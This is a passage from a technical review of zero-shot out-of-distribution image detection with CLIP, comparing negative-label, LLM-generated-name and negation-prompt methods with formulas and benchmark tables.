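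Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the expected error from using a finite number of labels, but the bound contains a factor of $e^{1.5/\tau}$. At τ = 0.01 this is about $10^{65}$, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The theorem also assumes that the related labels are true samples of related words, which the noisy copies are not.

### Phrases instead of single words

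English has no single word for a white peacock, so a photograph of one may match no negative label well. Chen and colleagues add a set of phrases, which they call a conjugated semantic pool (CSP), to fill such gaps. They pair each WordNet adjective with one of 14 broad nouns, picked at random, to get labels such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". The selection step still applies to these phrases, so it may remove "white creature" if the ID classes include cats and butterflies.

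Their model of word matching helps to explain why phrases might succeed where bigger dictionaries fail. Let V be the number of words available, $p_2$ the probability that an OOD image matches a word, and $p_0$ the probability that an ID image matches one of the farthest words. In the simplest version of the model, using the best share of the dictionary separates the average match counts of OOD and ID images by about

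$$0.385\,\sqrt{V}\,\frac{p_2-p_0}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

standard deviations. Suppose a user doubles the dictionary by adding obscure words that match no images. V doubles and both probabilities halve. When matches are rare, the two effects cancel and detection gets no better. A phrase like "white creature" fits images from many classes, so adding phrases can increase V and $p_2$ together.

The experiments allow a fair test, because Chen and colleagues held the prompts fixed while changing the labels:

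| Negative labels | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, Textures | FPR95, average | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.40% | 57.62% | 27.39% | 93.70% |
| Nouns and adjectives | 1.51% | 47.39% | 24.36% | 94.35% |
| Phrases | 13.94% | 18.74% | 20.67% | 95.10% |
| Nouns and phrases | 1.54% | 25.78% | 17.71% | 95.73% |

NegLabel uses nouns and adjectives as its negative labels. Its published FPR95 is 25.40%, so averaging over several prompts accounts for only about one point of the improvement. Replacing the adjectives with phrases lowers FPR95 by another 6.65 points.

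About four fifths of that reduction comes from Textures. Its categories are adjectives such as "striped" and "dotted", and "pattern" is one of the 14 nouns, so a phrase like "striped pattern" nearly names an OOD class. Several of the other nouns, including "landscape", "scene" and "vista", suit SUN and Places. As with NegLabel and plants, the benchmark may overstate the method's performance.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that many other sets of nouns also work, and that phrases help on tests without textures. FPR95 falls from 11.60% to 3.40% with ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, and from 29.16% to 12.07% on the test with bird photographs and birdless backgrounds.

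### A few clusters instead of thousands of words

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, shorten the list instead of extending it. They replace 11,508 nouns with 200 points in the text space:

1. Sort the nouns' embeddings into 500 clusters and keep the centre of each.
2. Measure how close each centre is to its nearest class name, and keep the 50 farthest centres.
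3. Find 150 class names at the edges of the ID classes. Mix each name's embedding with the nearest centre, giving the name a random weight between 0 and 0.5.

Clustering keeps many near-synonyms from outweighing the class names. The mixed points lie between the ID classes and the remaining centres, where near-OOD images are likely to fall.

Ding and Pang add these points to CLIPN, the detector with an extra text encoder for prompts containing "no", so their results aren't comparable with those of methods built on plain CLIP. On ImageNet-1k, CLIPN alone has an FPR95 of 31.10%. Adding all the raw nouns worsens it to 35.60%. Clustering without the distance filter gives 31.45%, and the filter without clustering gives 32.73%, so neither step alone improves on CLIPN. Together they give 26.51%, and adding the mixed points lowers this to 24.12%.

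These experiments also suggest that detectors can use names of related plants instead of the exact names of the iNaturalist plants. Ding and Pang removed every label that overlapped with an OOD class, but their method still lowered CLIPN's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 23.94% to 7.61% with the nouns, and to 0.89% with category names from ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. This conclusion may not hold if a second name for some of the same plants stayed on the list.

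All these lists come from general vocabularies. A language model can instead write labels for the specific task, as in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

### Adding generated pictures

Some classes are close in meaning but easy to tell apart by eye. A horse and a zebra are one example. Le, He and colleagues (2025), in *DualCnst*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture for every class name and every negative label. The detector then compares each test image with the pictures as well as the words. For label *i*, the combined similarity is

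$$\tilde{s}_i = 0.2\,s_i^{\text{image}} + 0.8\,s_i^{\text{text}}$$

and it takes the place of the ordinary similarity in NegLabel's formula.

The image part is itself a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the final layer of CLIP's image encoder and 15% each on the third, sixth and ninth layers. Earlier layers keep more visual detail, such as stripes, that the final embedding may lose. Image-to-image similarities are usually higher than image-to-text ones. This does no harm here because every label has a picture, and an offset shared by all labels cancels in the softmax.

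On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 falls from 25.40% to 21.45%, and AUROC rises from 94.21% to 94.72%. These values are from the paper's results table, though its text gives smaller gains in one place. Textures improves most, with FPR95 falling from 43.56% to 34.91%, as would be expected if the pictures add visual detail.

The method also helps when the ID and OOD classes are similar. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, FPR95 falls from 5.10% to 2.20%. With the sets swapped, it falls from 17.60% to 12.20%. These small tests are unstable, though. NegLabel's baseline FPR95 of 17.60% compares with 4.60% and 11.60% in earlier measurements on the same pair.

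Le and colleagues also argue theoretically that averaging several similarities per label reduces random variation. The argument assumes that the similarities are independent and have the same mean. Neither assumption is realistic, since all the layers belong to one encoder and image-to-image similarities are higher than image-to-text ones. The measured results support the method better than this argument does. The user has to generate thousands of pictures once for each new class list, and the generator has to be able to depict each label.

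### Whether the gains are large enough to matter

All methods below use CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as ID. Besides the four usual OOD collections, the table covers the cleaner ones from *NegRefine*: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and a set of images hand-picked from 12 common OOD datasets.

| Method | Usual: AUROC | Usual: FPR95 | Cleaner: AUROC | Cleaner: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.21% | 25.40% | 89.33% | 35.11% |
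| Words chosen by distance from images | 94.56% | 24.12% | – | – |
| Debiased score | 94.52% | 22.37% | – | – |
| DualCnst | 94.72% | 21.45% | – | – |
| CSP | 95.76% | 17.51% | 89.97% | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | – | – | 91.79% | 30.12% |

On the usual datasets, only CSP's gain is clearly larger than the effect ordinary prompt changes can have. Choosing words by their distance from images lowers FPR95 by 1.3 points, about as much as averaging several good prompts. The debiased score and DualCnst improve results by three to four points, while a poor prompt worsens NegLabel's results by eleven points.

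The source of the words matters even more. NegLabel's FPR95 rises to 48.06% when a list of common English words replaces WordNet. The debiased score lowers that to 42.78%, which is still far worse than plain NegLabel with WordNet. It is therefore better to choose the dictionary and the prompt before trying any of these corrections.

The usual OOD test collections may also be unable to measure further progress. *NegRefine* reports that, in samples checked by hand, 59.5% of Places images, 26.2% of SUN, 25.6% of Textures and only 2.5% of iNaturalist actually show an ImageNet-1k class. If the samples are representative, a detector that accepted 95% of these stray ID images and no other images in the collections would have an average FPR95 of about 27%. NegLabel's is already lower. The ID objects in these images may be small or partly hidden, so a good detector could reject more of them than of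 ordinary ID images, but some of the recent gains probably come from rejecting images that the detector should accept.

CSP's advantage over NegLabel shrinks from 7.89 points of FPR95 on the usual collections to 0.64 on the cleaner ones. NegRefine improves on CSP by 4.35 points on the cleaner collections, which is better evidence of progress than a similar gain on the usual ones. Researchers checked each of the 5,879 images in NINCO, the hardest of the cleaner sets. At the usual threshold, NegLabel wrongly accepts 68.70% of them, and NegRefine still accepts 61.96%.

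## Captioners and language models that propose unseen class names

Mined word lists are long because nobody knows in advance which words an unfamiliar image will match. A detector given the names of the OOD classes could use far fewer words. Several methods generate candidate names, either by captioning each test image or by prompting a language model for classes that might appear.

### Giving CLIP the true names

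Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much the right names are worth. They gave CLIP the names of both the ID and the OOD classes and used the ID names' share of the softmax as the score. This is NegLabel's formula without the grouping step, with the true OOD names as negative labels. The AUROC values, using CLIP ViT-B/32, are:

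| ID images | OOD images | ID names only | With OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The first two rows end at the same value because, once both lists are in use, swapping ID and OOD turns every score *p* into 1 − *p*, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. For SVHN, the only extra name was "number". The researchers also tried to separate the two CIFAR sets by eye and estimated their own AUROC at about 96%.

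These results are a reference point for other methods, because a real detector has to handle images that nobody expected. Fort and colleagues suggest the technique for users who know the names of likely outliers but have no pictures of them. These users can list the names to reject, but the list won't help with other outliers. Results with the true names also aren't a strict upper limit on performance, since other words may describe an image just as well as its official class name.

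### ZOC: words from a captioner

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, replaced the true names with words from a captioner, a network that writes descriptions of images. Their method, ZOC, needs one round of training before use. A text decoder learns from the images and captions of MS-COCO to predict a caption word by word from the output of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP itself doesn't change. Each test image then goes through three steps:

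1. The decoder writes a description, and ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position.
2. ZOC adds these words to the ID names, puts every name and word into the prompt "This is a photo of a [label]" and computes its similarity to the image.
3. A softmax over all the similarities gives the score, which is the total probability of the ID names.

This is the same score as with the true names, except that the extra words change from image to image. The paper uses one minus this value, so a high score means OOD.

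Captioners normally search for the single best description, but ZOC keeps 35 words at each position to produce varied guesses, since any one may be wrong. Esmaeilpour and colleagues chose this number using MS-COCO's validation images, where the meaningful words fell within the top 35.

ZOC can reject an OOD image even if the proposed words don't include the right name. In the paper's main example, the ID classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the test image shows a boat. The decoder never proposes "boat", but ZOC rejects the image because other proposed words fit it better than the six ID names do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best ID name has a similarity of 0.21 and three proposed words have 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. At τ = 0.01 the score is only 0.012, although none of the three words is a very good match.

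Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five small benchmarks, most of them made by splitting one dataset into ID and OOD classes. TinyImageNet is a 200-class version of ImageNet with small pictures. The baseline is the maximum softmax probability over the ID names, and the AUROC values are:

| ID classes | OOD classes | CLIP's softmax | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 88.0% | 93.0% |
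| 4 non-animals from CIFAR-10 | 10 animals from CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| 4 non-animals from CIFAR-10 | 50 animals from CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 20 from CIFAR-100 | The other 80 | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | The other 180 | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| Average | | 87.3% | 91.0% |

ZOC improves on the baseline in every row, but the baseline predates MCM, and a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap. No ID list has more than 20 names.

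### Why ZOC fails on long class lists

Jiang and colleagues included ZOC among the baselines for NegLabel. On ImageNet-1k, ZOC's average AUROC was 81.79%, about nine points below MCM's, so detection was worse with ZOC's proposed words than without any.

The main cause is probably overlap with the ID names. A captioner describes whatever is in the picture, so it also proposes words that fit ID images. Merging the two lists removes exact duplicates but not near-synonyms or broader terms. In one of the paper's error cases, "espresso" is an ID class and the decoder proposes "coffee", which leads ZOC to reject a photo of an espresso. ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds, and for nearly all of them a decoder trained on everyday captions will propose "dog" and words for a dog's parts or surroundings.

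CLIP tends to score specific labels higher than general ones, which gives some protection, but the terms for the proposed words add up. If 20 of these words each have a similarity 0.03 below that of the correct class, their terms together equal the correct class's term at τ = 0.01, and the score drops to 0.50. NegLabel avoids much of this problem by choosing words far from the class names, whereas ZOC chooses words close to the image, whatever the image shows.

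Another weakness is the decoder's limited vocabulary. The decoder learned from MS-COCO captions, which mostly describe common objects in ordinary words, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues note that it can't propose fine-grained names missing from those captions. Without a good proposal, an OOD image may match an ID name best. A picture of guacamole was classified as ID because the ID names included "frying pan". Many tractors also got fairly high ID scores because the ID classes included "school bus" and "go-kart". Longer lists of ID names make such errors more likely.

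ZOC is also slow. It runs a 24-layer decoder for every image, and a ten-word description can produce up to 350 words to compare. A user could embed the decoder's whole vocabulary in advance and look up each word's embedding, but the decoder would still have to run for each image. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites these image-by-image proposals as a reason ZOC is ill-suited to large datasets.

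### EOE: lookalikes from a language model

EOE (envisioning outlier exposure), the method in that paper, asks for all the names before any test image arrives. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, sees only the ID names and proposes classes that might be mistaken for them. There is a different prompt for each of three kinds of task:

- **Far-OOD.** The model first sorts the ID classes into broad categories. It then lists classes that look like these categories but have no direct relation to them. The main experiments use 500 names per list.
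- **Near-OOD.** For each ID class, the model suggests three classes that look similar but come from different domains.
- **Fine-grained.** The ID and OOD classes are of one type, such as birds. The model lists 500 other members of that type that aren't among the ID classes.

EOE deletes any proposal that exactly repeats an ID name and embeds the remaining L names once.

With $n_1,\dots,n_L$ as the image's similarities to the proposed names and $n_{\max}$ as the largest of them, the score is

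$$S_{\text{EOE}} = \frac{e^{s_{\max}}-\beta\,e^{n_{\max}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}+\sum_{m=1}^{L} e^{n_m}}$$

The temperature is 1 and β is 0.25. The proposed names count twice, once in the denominator and once in the penalty for the best match among them. The approximation used for MCM shows why the penalty is useful. If $\bar{a}$ is the mean similarity to all K + L names, EOE ranks images by approximately

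$$s_{\max}-\beta\,n_{\max}-(1-\beta)\,\bar{a}$$

When β is 0, the proposed names affect the score only through the average, which one good match among hundreds barely changes. When β is 1, the average drops out and the score is the best ID match minus the best proposed match. As with MCM, adding the same offset to every name's similarity doesn't change the score, for any β.

### How close the guesses come to the true names

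The EOE paper also includes results with the true OOD names, which show how much room for improvement the guesses leave. For the fine-grained tests, the researchers split a dataset's classes at random into an ID half and an OOD half. The FPR95 values with CLIP ViT-B/16 are:

| ID classes | OOD images | MCM | Maximum similarity | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Places | 44.71% | 63.67% | 30.16% | 13.24% |
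| ImageNet-1k | Textures | 57.85% | 86.61% | 57.53% | 24.29% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 9.70% | 4.20% | 0.20% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40% | 14.00% | 13.93% | 0.20% |
| 50 dishes | 51 other dishes | 43.38% | 41.73% | 37.95% | 11.34% |
| 100 bird species | 100 other species | 83.58% | 76.89% | 74.74% | 61.23% |

EOE achieves nearly half of the improvement that the true names would bring on Places, but almost none on Textures, probably because a language model asked for lookalike classes lists objects rather than surface patterns. CSP's phrases did much better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 25.78%, about as low as with the true names here.

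The relative gap between proposed names and true names is largest on near-OOD tasks. Using the true names nearly eliminates errors, so CLIP can tell these classes apart given the right names. EOE's near-OOD prompt may contribute to this gap because it instructs the language model to avoid the ID class's own group. Like NegLabel's selection step, this tends to exclude "zebra" when "horse" is an ID class.

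For the bird species, however, the detector accepts 61.23% of the OOD birds even with the true names, so most of the errors come from CLIP's difficulty in telling species apart. A list of proposals is unlikely to fix that. EOE's average AUROC over all four fine-grained tests is 81.82%, practically the same as the 81.77% of plain maximum similarity, which uses no proposals.

Existing methods already made few errors on far-OOD images when the ID list was narrow, so EOE had little room to improve. EOE's FPR95 averages 0.21% over birds, cars, dishes and pets, compared with 2.68% for MCM and 0.69% for the maximum similarity. With cars as ID and Places as OOD, EOE does slightly better than using the true OOD class names (0.06% against 0.07%).

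Like ZOC, EOE can detect an OOD image without naming its class correctly. With ImageNet-10 as ID, GPT-3.5 proposed "submarine", and photographs of steam locomotives matched that name better than any other on the list. With ImageNet-20 as ID, photographs of antelopes best matched "giraffe".

On ImageNet-1k, EOE averages an FPR95 of 30.09% and an AUROC of 92.96% over the four usual OOD collections, compared with 42.77% and 90.77% for MCM. With 500 names, EOE has a higher AUROC than NegLabel with its 1,000 farthest words (91.60%), but a lower one than NegLabel with the full 10,000 (94.21%). The two methods also use different scores and prompts, so these results don't compare the names alone. They still suggest that a language model's guesses are more useful per word than distant dictionary words, but embedding thousands of extra words takes so little compute that a shorter list is only a small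 advantage.

### Which parts of EOE matter

Most of EOE's improvement on ImageNet-1k comes from the penalty. The table shows the average FPR95 for different values of β, with 500 names for ImageNet-1k and the fine-grained tests and three names per class for near-OOD:

| | ImageNet-1k | Near-OOD | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, without proposals | 42.77% | 11.20% | 68.72% |
| β = 0 | 37.54% | 11.45% | 65.39% |
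| β = 0.25 | 30.09% | 9.07% | 60.52% |
| β = 0.5 | 28.52% | 9.73% | 56.51% |
| β = 0.75 | 29.55% | 16.62% | 54.52% |
| β = 1 | 32.12% | 31.30% | 55.55% |

Without the penalty, adding the names to the denominator lowers the FPR95 on ImageNet-1k by about 5 points, and the penalty at β = 0.25 lowers it by another 7. A large β hurts near-OOD detection because an ID image often resembles one of the lookalikes proposed for its own class, and at β = 1 that match counts against the image as much as the correct name counts for it. The default of 0.25 is the safest choice for a user who doesn't know which kind of OOD image to expect, though it isn't the best value for ImageNet-1k or the fine-grained tests.

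The wording of the prompt matters less than the paper's emphasis on visual similarity might suggest. The researchers also tried asking for classes that look *dissimilar* to the ID classes, and dropping any mention of appearance. They tested the resulting names on Textures and NINCO with ImageNet-1k as ID, and on the split of Food-101. The average FPR95 was 56.37% with similar-looking classes, only 1.6 points higher with dissimilar ones (57.98%), and 60.64% without the visual condition. The choice of language model also isn't critical. With ImageNet-10 as ID, names from Anthropic's Claude 2 and the much smaller LLaMA2-7B both gave a lower FPR95 than names from GPT-3.5.

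Proposing more names per class can help or hurt detection. With ImageNet-10 as ID, going from one to three to ten proposals per class lowers the FPR95 from 7.40% to 4.20% and then 3.63%. With ImageNet-20 as ID, it rises from 9.40% to 13.93% and then 16.20%. Overlap is a likely reason, because ImageNet-20 already contains several closely related animals, including an eft, a common newt and a spotted salamander. A language model asked for more lookalikes may well name another amphibian that also fits the ID images. For ImageNet-20 alone, the researchers also removed proposals whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with an ID name, evidently because deleting exact repeats left too much overlap. A user with a new class list has no test images for checking whether the list needs this stricter filter.

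The researchers acknowledge two other limits. First, the language model must have information about the ID classes. If the classes are too specialised or too new, the researchers suggest asking the model whether it understands them and using MCM if it answers no, although this relies on the answer being correct. They also suggest describing the classes' appearance in the prompt. Second, the user has to choose among three prompts, which requires some idea of what the OOD images will be. The researchers report that the far-OOD prompt alone still beats MCM in most cases.

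### Proposals that use images

Outlier exposure, which gave EOE its name, originally meant training a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when shown known outlier images. CLIP embeds images and texts in a shared space, so texts can be used instead. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park et al., 2023) uses single words, descriptions and full captions as outliers. The longer texts can specify what an unfamiliar object looks like, while a name alone leaves that to CLIP. The method isn't zero-shot, because the texts are used to train a classifier that also learns from ID images.

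MM-OOD (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Vision Also You Need*) keeps EOE's score but generates the names with LLaVA, an open model that accepts both images and text. Its near-OOD branch averages the CLIP embeddings of each ID class's images and picks the image closest to the average. LLaVA then receives this image with the class name and suggests lookalikes. The prompt includes sample answers, such as "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for a husky.

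Showing ID images to LLaVA worked badly for far-OOD tasks, because its suggestions stayed too close to those images. The far-OOD branch therefore shows it a generated picture of something unfamiliar:

1. GPT-4 sorts the ID classes into broad categories.
2. LLaVA drafts names of possible outliers, and the method selects the one least like those categories.
3. Stable Diffusion makes a picture of that outlier.
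4. LLaVA sees the picture and proposes the final list of names.

For a user who can't tell which branch to use, Xu and colleagues suggest taking half of the names from each.

MM-OOD's near-OOD results look good. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, its FPR95 is 3.84%, compared with 7.01% for the paper's own run of EOE. With the sets swapped, the values are 5.18% and 6.37%. But baseline results on these small sets again vary between papers. On the swapped pair, MCM's FPR95 is 9.05% in this paper and 17.40% in the EOE paper, a difference several times larger than MM-OOD's advantage over EOE.

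There is little evidence that the far-OOD branch is worth the effort. Its FPR95 averages 1.43% across birds, cars, dishes and pets, compared with 1.65% for EOE with LLaVA and 1.59% for plain maximum similarity, which needs no proposed names. The improvement over maximum similarity comes from dishes, and maximum similarity is slightly better on birds and pets. When Xu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's names with random WordNet words in the bird test, the FPR95 rose only from 3.90% to 4.30%.

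On ImageNet-1k, MM-OOD has an FPR95 between 57% and 60%, depending on the number of broad categories. EOE with LLaVA is about one point worse. Both rates are much higher than the 42.77% that the EOE paper reports for MCM, which uses no proposed names. The papers' setups may differ, since MCM does worse on birds in the MM-OOD paper than in the EOE paper. The MM-OOD paper also omits MCM from its ImageNet-1k comparison. Even so, these results give no reason to choose MM-OOD for a long class list.

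### One list per image or one per task

The methods need different kinds of data, and not all of them are zero-shot:

| Method | Source of the outlier names | When | ID images | Training beyond CLIP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True names | The user | Once per task | No | No |
| ZOC | A captioner | For every image | No | Captioner, on MS-COCO |
| EOE | A language model | Once per task | No | No |
| Textual outlier exposure | Generated texts | Before training | Yes | Classifier |
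| MM-OOD, near | A multimodal model shown ID images | Once per task | Yes | No |
| MM-OOD, far | A multimodal model shown a generated picture | Once per task | No | No |

EOE and the far-OOD branch of MM-OOD are zero-shot in the strictest sense, because they need only the ID names and existing models. ZOC meets Miyai and colleagues' definition of zero-shot, which allows training on other data. The near-OOD branch of MM-OOD involves no training, but it doesn't meet that definition because it selects an image from each ID class. Using the true names of the OOD classes requires no images but assumes information that a detector normally lacks.

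A captioner generates names from the image itself, so no one has to list in advance every unfamiliar object that might appear. But it also captions ID images, and a useful description of an ID image is almost certain to compete with the correct class name. A better captioner would widen the vocabulary without removing this conflict, and might make it worse by naming ID objects more precisely. The detector would then need a reliable way to decide whether "coffee" is a new class or another name for "espresso".

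A list made once per task is easier to control because the user can read it and remove synonyms and subtypes of the ID classes. Reusing it for every image takes almost no extra computation. But the 500 names are guesses, and detection suffers when they miss a whole kind of image, as the results on Textures show. As a compromise, some later detectors generate or choose labels after processing some of the test images. EOE is the best supported of these methods for a fixed list, but on ImageNet-1k a large mined vocabulary still performs better and needs no language model.

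## Negation prompts and CLIP's weak grasp of "not"

Negation prompts fail with plain CLIP because "a photo of a dog" and "a photo with no dog" have almost the same embedding. Both mention a dog, and the word "no" changes little. If CLIP could tell them apart, a detector could compare the image with a pair of prompts like this for each ID class, and reject the image if the "no" prompt matched better for every class. It could then reject a tractor without anyone having to think of the word "tractor", whereas a detector that uses negative labels needs a word for whatever might turn up.

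In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea by classifying the images of eight datasets, once with the prompt "this is a photo of a [class]" and once with "this is not a photo of a [class]". If CLIP handled "not" correctly, the negated prompt for the correct class would be the worst match and accuracy would fall to nearly zero, but it fell by only 0.98 points on average.

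The rule is also hard to satisfy with a long class list, because an OOD image has to pass a separate comparison for every class. If each comparison were right 99.9% of the time and the errors were independent, a detector with 1,000 classes would reject only 37% of OOD images.

### How often CLIP gets negation wrong

The existence test in VALSE, a benchmark for models that combine images and language, closely resembles the comparison such a detector would make. It has about 500 images, each with a true and a false sentence that differ only in the word "no", such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) found in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* that CLIP gives the true sentence the higher similarity in 68.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors seem to come from how CLIP reads the image, since among images that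 show the named object, accuracy was 85% when the object filled at least a tenth of the picture.

Quantmeyer and his co-authors also traced where the text encoder processes the word "no". They ran the encoder on the sentence without "no", replaced its internal values at one layer and one word position with those from the negated sentence, and measured how much of the negation's effect on image-text similarity this restored. In the early layers, only the position of "no" itself had much effect. At layer 4, the information moved towards the end of the sentence, and in the last layers it was concentrated at the final position, which supplies the text embedding, so information about "no" does reach the output. The parts of the network that attend to "no" behaved the same way in correct and incorrect cases, so they don't explain the errors.

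*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes. For each attribute, CLIP had to match the image to one of two prompts, such as one describing a person wearing glasses and one describing a person "not wearing glasses". Average accuracy, with both answers weighted equally, was 60.8%. The same model chooses correctly among 1,000 ImageNet classes 73.4% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the problem with negation, because some facial attributes are hard to recognise even without it.

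The clearest evidence comes from NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the model chooses the correct description of an image from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs from Pascal-VOC, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the image includes, but only 3% of the time when it stated what the image does not include. The second result is far below chance because some of the wrong options say that an object in the picture is absent. CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a high score with "This image does not include a dog" because the sentence mentions a dog. Larger CLIP models and newer models of the same type, such as SigLIP, did no better.

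Web captions are a likely cause of CLIP's weak grasp of "not", because people usually write what a picture shows and seldom what it lacks. Park and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, and found negation in only 0.70% of its 414 million captions. Even in those captions, the negation often doesn't refer to anything visible, as with a picture of ribs whose caption includes "You will NOT fail with this technique".

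CLIP's loss also does little to train the encoders to use the word "not". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so matching the nouns is enough to pick the correct caption. But different training doesn't entirely remove the problem, since *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 generative models also lost accuracy when questions about images contained a negation.

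### CLIPN: a separate encoder for "no"

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network for this comparison. They kept CLIP's two encoders unchanged and added a copy of the text encoder for "no" prompts. They trained the copy on CC3M, about three million captioned web images. Each "no" text is a caption with a phrase such as "a photo without" in front. In the best-performing version, trained vectors replace the negative words, so the prompt contains no readable "without".

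Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image *i* to caption *j*, and $s^{\text{no}}_{ij}$ its similarity to the "no" version of that caption. A softmax over these two gives the probability of the "no" version:

$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij}=\frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

For a batch of N images and captions, the main loss is

$$L_{\text{match}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\bigr)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

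It lowers the probability of "no" for an image's own caption and raises it for all other captions. Some of these targets are wrong, since two photographs in a batch may both show dogs, and the caption of one may also fit the other.

Another loss pushes each caption's embedding $t_i$ away from the embedding $t^{\text{no}}_i$ of its "no" version. Apart from a constant, it is

$$L_{\text{opposite}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl(2-\lVert t_i-t^{\text{no}}_i\rVert\bigr)$$

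The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the embeddings point in opposite directions. Training can't satisfy both losses completely because CLIP's similarities are nearly always positive. An opposite embedding would therefore have a negative similarity to almost every image, and the "no" prompt would score lower than the standard prompt even when it should score higher. The added loss still raised the average AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 91.01% to 93.10%.

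Wang and colleagues propose two ways to reach a decision. Let $p_k$ be CLIP's usual probability for class *k* and $p^{\text{no}}_k$ the probability of "no" for that class. *Competing-to-win* looks only at the best-matching class, $k^*$, and rejects the image if "no" is more likely than not:

$$S_{\text{CTW}}=1-p^{\text{no}}_{k^*}$$

*Agreeing-to-differ* averages over all the classes, giving more weight to those that fit the image:

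$$S_{\text{ATD}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,(1-p^{\text{no}}_k)$$

It treats $1-S_{\text{ATD}}$ as the probability of an extra, unknown class, and rejects the image if this is higher than every $p_k$.

The average helps when CLIP confuses two ID classes. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a probability of 0.51 for "malamute" and 0.49 for "husky", and the probabilities of "no" are 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. Competing-to-win checks only "malamute" and rejects the image with a score of 0.3. Agreeing-to-differ gives a score of 0.594, which leaves a probability of 0.406 for the unknown class. This is below 0.51, so the detector accepts the image.

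Both rules have a built-in threshold, which would be useful to someone who has only class names. But the agreeing-to-differ threshold looks unreliable when the classes are similar. If five breeds each have a probability of 0.2, and "no" has a probability of 0.25 for each, the unknown class gets 0.25, more than any breed, and the detector rejects the image. AUROC and FPR95 don't test the built-in thresholds.

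### CLIPN's results on ImageNet-1k

The published comparison favours CLIPN in one respect. Wang and colleagues copied MCM's result from Ming and colleagues, who used a different CLIP model. CLIPN builds on a version trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. The table adds the maximum similarity, for which results exist with both models:

| Score | Base model | AUROC | FPR95 |
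|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity | OpenAI's CLIP | 83.59% | 69.08% |
| MCM | OpenAI's CLIP | 90.77% | 42.74% |
| Maximum similarity | LAION-2B version | 88.82% | 52.49% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | LAION-2B version | 86.35% | 38.59% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | LAION-2B version | 93.10% | 31.10% |

The maximum similarity has a much lower FPR95 in the CLIPN paper than in the earlier one, so the base model or the prompts may account for part of CLIPN's lead over MCM. Within the CLIPN paper, agreeing-to-differ lowers FPR95 by 21 points compared with the maximum similarity, which is good evidence that the extra encoder helps. The decision rule also matters a great deal, since competing-to-win has a worse AUROC than the maximum similarity, although its FPR95 is better.

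On the small benchmarks from the ZOC paper, CLIPN does about as well as ZOC's captioner. Its AUROC is 90.08% on the CIFAR-10 split and 82.51% on the CIFAR-100 split, compared with 93% and 82.1% for ZOC, though the two methods again use different base models. Unlike ZOC, CLIPN works on long class lists, and it adds almost no computation per image because the user can embed all the "no" prompts in advance.

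CLIPN counts as zero-shot under Miyai and colleagues' definition, because its extra training uses no ID images. But it uses training data to fine-tune CLIP and adjust its prompts, and the stricter definition in *NegRefine* allows neither. Methods that learn negative prompts from labelled ID images aren't zero-shot under either definition.

NegLabel, which names other things instead of negating the classes, is both simpler and more accurate on this benchmark (94.21% AUROC and 25.40% FPR95).

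### Retraining on negated captions

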